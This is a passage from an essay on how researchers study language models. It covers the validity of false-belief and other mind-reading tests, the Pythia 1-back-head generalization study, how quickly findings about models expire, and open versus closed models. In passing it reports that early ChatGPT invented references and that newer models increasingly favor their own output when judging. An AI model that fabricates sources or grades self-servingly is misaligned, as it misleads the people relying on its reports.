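This weakens claims about a model's personality, but it applies only partly to tests of ability, because a story about a misplaced book has a right answer for a model, unlike "I like to go to parties". The true-belief versions of the false belief passages that Trott uses also guard against this kind of bias. They work like reversed questions, because a model that always favors the object's first location gets half the passages wrong.

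Sühr and colleagues recommend tests designed for AI, but these need the same validation as tests borrowed from humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that researchers built from the behavior of language models. The questionnaire reliably sorted the models' answers into five traits, but four of the five predicted neither how people perceived a model's behavior nor objective measures of that behavior.

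### Tests that hide an ability

Tests on animals have also had the opposite problem of making a capable animal look incapable. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe experiments on whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container to a new place out of sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and other tasks now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

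Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in arithmetic, where language models have struggled to add large numbers partly because their software splits the numbers into tokens in awkward places. Splitting them from right to left instead can greatly improve the answers. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call such obstacles auxiliary demands, meaning anything a task requires besides the ability under study. Some small models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge the sentences.

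A famous example of the opposite mistake is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

To compare species fairly, researchers therefore have to rule out shortcuts that could let a subject succeed without the ability, and remove demands that could make it fail despite having the ability. Using the same procedure for everyone doesn't guarantee either. In the false belief experiment with GPT-3, people and the model were given the same wording, but people completed the last sentence on a new page and couldn't look back at the story. They had to rely on memory, while the model could draw on every word of the story as it answered.

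### Trott's checks

Trott treats the critics' objection as a research question. A test has what he calls differential construct validity if it measures one thing in people and another in models. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, he proposes investigating this by checking whether different tests of the same ability agree, comparing how the ability develops, and identifying the mechanisms behind a model's answers. In their study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues leave open whether the false belief task has this problem. They add that the task may not be a clean measure of reasoning about minds even in people.

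EPITOME, a set of six tests of reasoning about minds, is a precedent for the first check. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave it to people and to the version of GPT-3 used in the earlier false belief study, and reported the results in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. The model is long obsolete, but the results show what a single test can miss. The figures are percentages of the available score. The last test has two rows because the researchers ran two versions of it.

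| Test | What it requires | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Tracking a mistaken belief | 83 | 74 |
| Recursive mindreading | Following "Anne knows that Bob believes that…" | 84 | 73 |
| Short story | Inferring characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 46 | 62 |
| Strange stories | Explaining why someone says what they don't literally mean | 86 | 83 |
| Indirect requests | Telling whether "it's cold in here" is a request | 63 | 50 |
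| Scalar implicature, version 1 | Deciding whether "some" means "not all" | 59 | 25 |
| Scalar implicature, version 2 | Deciding whether a number such as "two" means "only two" | 73 | 45 |

GPT-3 scored above most people on the short story test and far below them on the last test, so its ranking against people depends on which test is used. Its success on the story also looks less like insight into minds once reading comprehension is taken into account. GPT-3 answered every ordinary comprehension question about the story correctly, and its score on the characters' feelings was about average compared with people who did the same.

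The meaning of the indirect requests depended on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew that the heater was broken, "it's cold in here" was probably a complaint and not a request to turn it on. People took this into account, but GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, so it was right exactly half the time. That wasn't significantly worse than the human score, so comparing only the totals would have suggested that the model did about as well as people. Meyer and colleagues found the same bias in questionnaires. Here it appeared in a test with right answers, and balanced questions again revealed it.

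Trott (2025) raises another problem with totals in *An overlooked problem with LLM benchmarks*. He writes that proxies for a capability "may not map linearly onto the capability itself". GPT-3's 74% on the false belief task doesn't mean that it had nine tenths of the human ability.

Agreement across tests is a hard standard, and people don't meet it well either. Jones and colleagues note that a person's score on one test of reasoning about minds often doesn't predict their score on another well. If a model's results are uneven, then, the model may differ from people, or the tests may not measure a single ability. Jones and colleagues also respond to the suspicion that models pass by exploiting word patterns in the stories. They argue that people are sensitive to such patterns too and could be using the same shortcuts, in which case the test would be flawed for both.

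Rivière and colleagues have since carried out the developmental check. A model should learn to follow a story's facts before it learns to follow what the characters believe, so the researchers tested OLMo 2 13B, one of the best performers among the 41 models, at successive stages of its training. The model generally learned where the object was at the start and end of the story before it did well on beliefs, and it was usually more accurate about the object's location than about the beliefs. These results are consistent with the expected order.

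Other results fit badly. In the story about the book, Anna moves it herself, so she knows where it is. Yet when a passage like this ended with what the mover "thinks", the model favored the old location, and more strongly if the other character had missed the move. The model could usually name the character who moved the object but not the one who first put it down, even though it tracked that character's beliefs best. The researchers suggest that the task may measure several overlapping sensitivities rather than one ability. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, and it is a reason not to interpret this model's score the way one would interpret a person's.

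Work on mechanisms has the furthest to go. Probing alone isn't enough, since it may find information that a model never uses. Trott and colleagues suggest looking for a set of components that the model uses consistently across many different stories about beliefs. Finding one would make it hard to attribute the model's success to the wording of a few passages. But to show that the test measures the same thing in people, researchers would also need to know enough about the human mechanism to compare the two, and they don't. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) lists how test-takers arrive at their answers as only one of five kinds of evidence for what a score means. The others are the test's content, how its parts relate to one another, how its scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using it.

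### One person, a chorus or a language

All these checks still compare a model with a person, and Trott ends his 2023 essay by doubting that this is the right comparison. He suspects that researchers compare models with people because models produce language, which feels particularly human. He suggests that this may be a "category error", and that a model might be more like a chorus of voices, a society, a physical system that passes through different states, or language itself. He doesn't choose among these or explain how the choice would affect an experiment, though the effect would be considerable.

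If a model is like one person, a researcher can take one answer per question and expect the answers to be consistent. Meyer and colleagues did this by recording each model's answers with random variation switched off, though they acknowledge that what counts as an individual model is an open question. If a model is more like a chorus, the researcher should collect many answers to each question and compare their spread with that of a human population. Trott and colleagues did something similar when they compared a model's odds for each location with the proportions of people who chose it. The chorus analogy would not automatically excuse the bias in the questionnaires, because a crowd of people who each answer consistently should show little bias on average. Sampling many answers from a model would show whether it behaves like such a crowd.

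A society also has roles and factions, so a researcher would vary the role a model plays and treat the changes as a finding instead of a nuisance. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between courses of action as an adviser, as an agent, on someone else's behalf or as a judge of someone's behavior. The role shifted some models' answers several times as much as others'. In an earlier study, the same group found that two Russian models made individualist choices in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others, so averaging their choices would have made them look moderate.

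If a model is most like language itself, its score mainly reflects the text it learned from. Changing that text, or the language of the questions, should then change the answers. The earlier study by Didenko's group gives this some support, since switching the language of a question often changed the answers more than switching models did. On the group's later benchmark, models largely kept their rank order when the questions were translated into Russian, so differences between models matter too.

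The language analogy best suits Trott's own use of models. To find out how much of a human ability could come from text, he needs the model to be a good summary of what text contains, not an individual with beliefs about other people's beliefs. Construct validity still matters, but the question becomes what the test measures in people, because if a summary of text can pass it, people might be passing it the same way.

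## Whether findings about one model hold for others

Even if a language model is a good summary of what text contains, a finding about it may not hold for the next model. Trott's GPT-3 study is an extreme case because OpenAI has retired the model, so nobody can repeat the experiment. He and his colleagues could only run the test again on 41 other models. Models often become unavailable in this way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study no longer accepted queries by August 2026.

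### The moving target

Findings about older models may also not hold for newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of the period. They counted 22 findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the effect was left. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. One of the original studies, from 2023, found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely invent a reference.

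Slow publication makes this worse. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, though the article acknowledged this limitation.

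Most of the findings that no longer held were about failures, such as miscounting letters, which developers have good reason to fix. Findings about preferences held up better, and models' tendency to favor their own output when judging had grown stronger. Widely cited findings probably include a disproportionate number of embarrassing failures, so these figures may exaggerate how quickly findings about models go out of date in general.

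In 2023 Trott accepted the objection about how fast models change and wrote that explanations must generalize, but he did not say how a finding about one model could apply to another. In March 2025 he published a post, *LLM-ology and the "moving target" problem*, on how a science of language models can keep up with the technology. He gave a fuller answer later that year in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which considers which other models a finding applies to, and in what respect. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, also from 2025, makes the related argument that knowing whether a model can do a task counts as scientific knowledge only with an account of why and under what conditions.

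### Samples of models

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A researcher can study one instance just to describe it, but most researchers who study mechanisms want to make general claims. They are therefore treating the instance as a sample and need to say what population it represents. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Existing models are also not a random selection of possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

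Trott quotes Chris Olah and co-authors on why it matters whether different networks develop the same features. If they do, researchers can catalogue the features in something like a periodic table. If they mostly don't, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Researchers can't tell whether two models share a mechanism until they decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott explains the difficulty using attention heads, which are components of the transformer, the type of network behind BERT and the GPT models. Each layer has several heads. In a model that processes text from left to right, a head divides its attention for each token among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. The head then passes along information from each of these tokens in proportion to the token's share.

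In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, a small open model with six layers of four heads each. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", these heads link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". The researcher reports that they are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If somebody retrained the model from different random weights, the researcher would have no reason to expect the same two heads to make these links, because the head numbers are only labels. A layer combines the output of all its heads, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, would not change the model's behavior.

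Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they make claims about rodent brains in general, because no two brains are identical. They group cells from different animals into categories by features such as gene expression, connections, development and firing rate, and keep revising those categories. Trott proposes five ways mechanisms in two models may correspond. The examples here are hypothetical claims about noun phrase heads.

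| Correspondence | What the mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Disabling the heads makes both models confuse which adjective belongs to which noun. |
| Developmental | When they form | The heads form in both models after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Positional | Where they are | The heads are about halfway up the layers in both models. |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | In both models, the heads come one layer after heads that attend to the preceding token. |
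| Configurational | The geometry of their weights | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights. |

Trott thinks only the functional correspondence is strictly necessary, because different systems can do the same job in different ways. The others strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same, and a mismatch can also be informative. Induction circuits, which track repeated tokens, correspond across models in the first four ways, but he knows of no study of the fifth.

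He also suggests that induction circuits turned up so reliably because researchers defined them by what they do with tokens, and because tracking repeated tokens clearly helps a model predict the next one. Both reasons would apply less to a mechanism for tracking false beliefs, since the concept comes from human psychology and few passages of text depend on it.

### The test on 1-back heads

To try out the scheme, Trott chose one of the simplest mechanisms he could find, the 1-back head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. He studied four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For each size, he used nine models trained from different random starting weights, 36 in all, and examined saved copies of each from 16 points in its training.

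He ran these copies on sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for every head:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention the head gives at token i to the token before it. The average leaves out the first token because nothing precedes it. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8, so on average it gives 80% of its attention to the preceding token.

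In all four sizes, strong 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve relating each model's highest score to the training step explained 95% of the variation. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads gave a larger share of attention to the preceding token.

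The agreement on timing is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because any two scores that start low, rise once and stay high will be strongly correlated. Only four of the 16 saved copies came from after step 1,000, so the study could not date the rise very precisely. All 36 models also learned from the same data. Trott chose such similar models deliberately, reasoning that if findings don't carry over between them, they are unlikely to carry over between models that differ more. The study passes that minimum test but can't show whether the 2-billion-token mark would hold for a model trained on other text.

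Trott also cautions that he measured only where the heads attend. As with probing, only an experiment that disables the heads could show whether the model's predictions depend on them.

### From small models to large ones

Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, describes a study he did with Pamela Rivière on how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, some attention heads began attending from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model began to tell the meanings apart. Disabling those heads reduced this ability more than disabling random ones did, but didn't eliminate it.

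The heads in small and large models differed. When the researchers varied the sentences, for instance by moving the clue to the meaning, the small models' heads performed poorly. They may have been just 1-back heads that happened to attend to the right word. Heads in the larger models performed better, which suggests that they track what modifies a noun wherever it appears. Larger models also had more heads with overlapping functions, so disabling one had less effect. A researcher who had examined only the 14-million-weight model could have identified the behavior correctly but been wrong about how larger models produce it.

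Findings about how models change during training seem to carry over better. Tyler Chang and co-authors compared transformers with n-gram models, which predict words from counts alone. A 2-gram model, for example, estimates the probability of "iguana" after "that" by dividing the count of "that iguana" in a text by the count of "that". Early in training, the transformers' predictions most resembled those of a model that counts single words. They later resembled those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. Trott says researchers have found this progression in models of many sizes, trained on different collections of text.

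Trott has also found that large models trained from different random starting weights are more alike than small ones. If that trend continues, findings about one very large model may apply more safely to other models of its size than findings about one tiny model would. But extending the trend from models with 410 million weights to models many times that size is itself an extrapolation.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott draws on the philosopher Daniel Steel to discuss the general form of this problem. To know whether a studied case is similar enough to another, a researcher seems to need the knowledge of the other case that the study was meant to supply. A government that pilots a welfare-to-work program in one place faces the same problem when predicting its effects elsewhere. Researchers who study language models can partly get around it by testing models of intermediate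 size and checking whether a finding holds at each size.

Automated tools might make extrapolation less necessary by letting researchers search every new model for its circuits. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how models differ. The tools would also need access to each model's internals, which the makers of commercial models don't provide.

### How open a model must be

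In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett, Trott and colleagues describe what researchers can learn with different kinds of access. A closed model is a product that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. The most open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with their weights, training data, training code and copies saved during training.

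Closed models create three problems. First, they change over time. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance on a test of recognizing prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Even when researchers know which version a study used, they can't test it again once the company retires it.

The answer may also depend on more than the language model. The product may add hidden instructions, search the web, use a calculator or filter the output, and an outsider can't tell which part produced the result.

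Closed models also generally don't provide the probabilities of words chosen by the user, which many tests require. For example, a researcher may give a model a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something, then check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if its first choice is neither. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has provided such probabilities since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1. Researchers therefore can't run Trott's log-odds version of the false belief task on today's closed models.

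| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only if its version is fixed | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if the model's own contribution is also known | Yes |
| Explaining behavior from outputs | Only if the missing information is also supplied | Yes |
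| Explaining behavior from internal states | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

Studying only open models is a considerable limitation, since the most capable and most widely used models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody should accept claims about a closed model's performance without evidence that the researchers dealt with these problems. This is a good reason to distrust a small difference between two products, but it helps less when only closed models have the ability being studied. A researcher may then show that the ability exists, but has to leave the explanation to the company.

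They make exceptions for studies of how people use these products and of the harm the products may cause. Even so, the restriction weakens one of Trott's 2023 arguments, that models deserve study because they are widely used. Research on Pythia or OLMo helps users of ChatGPT only if the findings carry over, and the secrecy of closed models makes that hard to check. The restriction matters much less for his other use of models, as a baseline for what people could learn from text, because a known training set is more important for that purpose than the best score.

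### Research that outlasts a model

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter proposes looking for failures that many models share, an approach that can include closed models. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (March 2026), he argues that such a failure may reveal a limit of the technology, while nobody needs to know which of two obsolete models scored higher.

Reiter's example is an experiment in which members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. Whichever model they used, they did worse than a control group that relied on ordinary means such as web search. But all three models did much better when they were given the scenario directly. Reiter concludes that the models had the medical knowledge but lacked the skill to get the right information from a patient. Unlike a ranking of the three models, this conclusion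 gives researchers a specific weakness to look for in later ones.

A shared failure can still disappear. Models of one generation have similar designs and training, so they may fail and improve together. Queen and Zou found that even some apparently structural limits had weakened, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Reiter's approach identifies findings that are more likely to last, but researchers have to test later models to learn whether they do.

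Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, build that wait into the method. Researchers settle their prompts and analysis on current models, publish the plan with rules for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model to appear. Because researchers can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, this is meant to prevent p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears.

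Researchers tested whether false results from one model would reappear in the next model released. They used two questions with known answers. The share of peer reviews from 2020 that were AI-generated should be zero, and the second of two days' food logs should be lower in calories half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, they counted a result as false if it was at least 3% on the first question or 53% on the second. The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 false results about reviews and 32 of 44 about food. In a preregistered test, six of seven disappeared. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

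The food result is less impressive than it looks because it is close to what chance would produce. A model choosing at random between the logs in each of 100 pairs would reach the threshold of 53 about 31% of the time. A result that reached it by luck would therefore fail to recur about 69% of the time, and the observed rate was 73%. The method would still have caught the lucky results, and when Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the food data, those effects appeared in the next model about as often as in a second measurement of the same model.

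The protocol would directly test whether a finding in LLM-ology carries over, though only from one model to the next. Its trial used closed products that nobody outside the companies can inspect, but researchers could apply it to mechanisms by using open models. Trott says one mark of progress would be a family tree of models that could be used to predict which ones share which mechanisms. Somebody could start on this with his own result, by registering the prediction that 1-back heads will form after about 2 billion tokens in the next model from a different family to be released with copies saved during its training.
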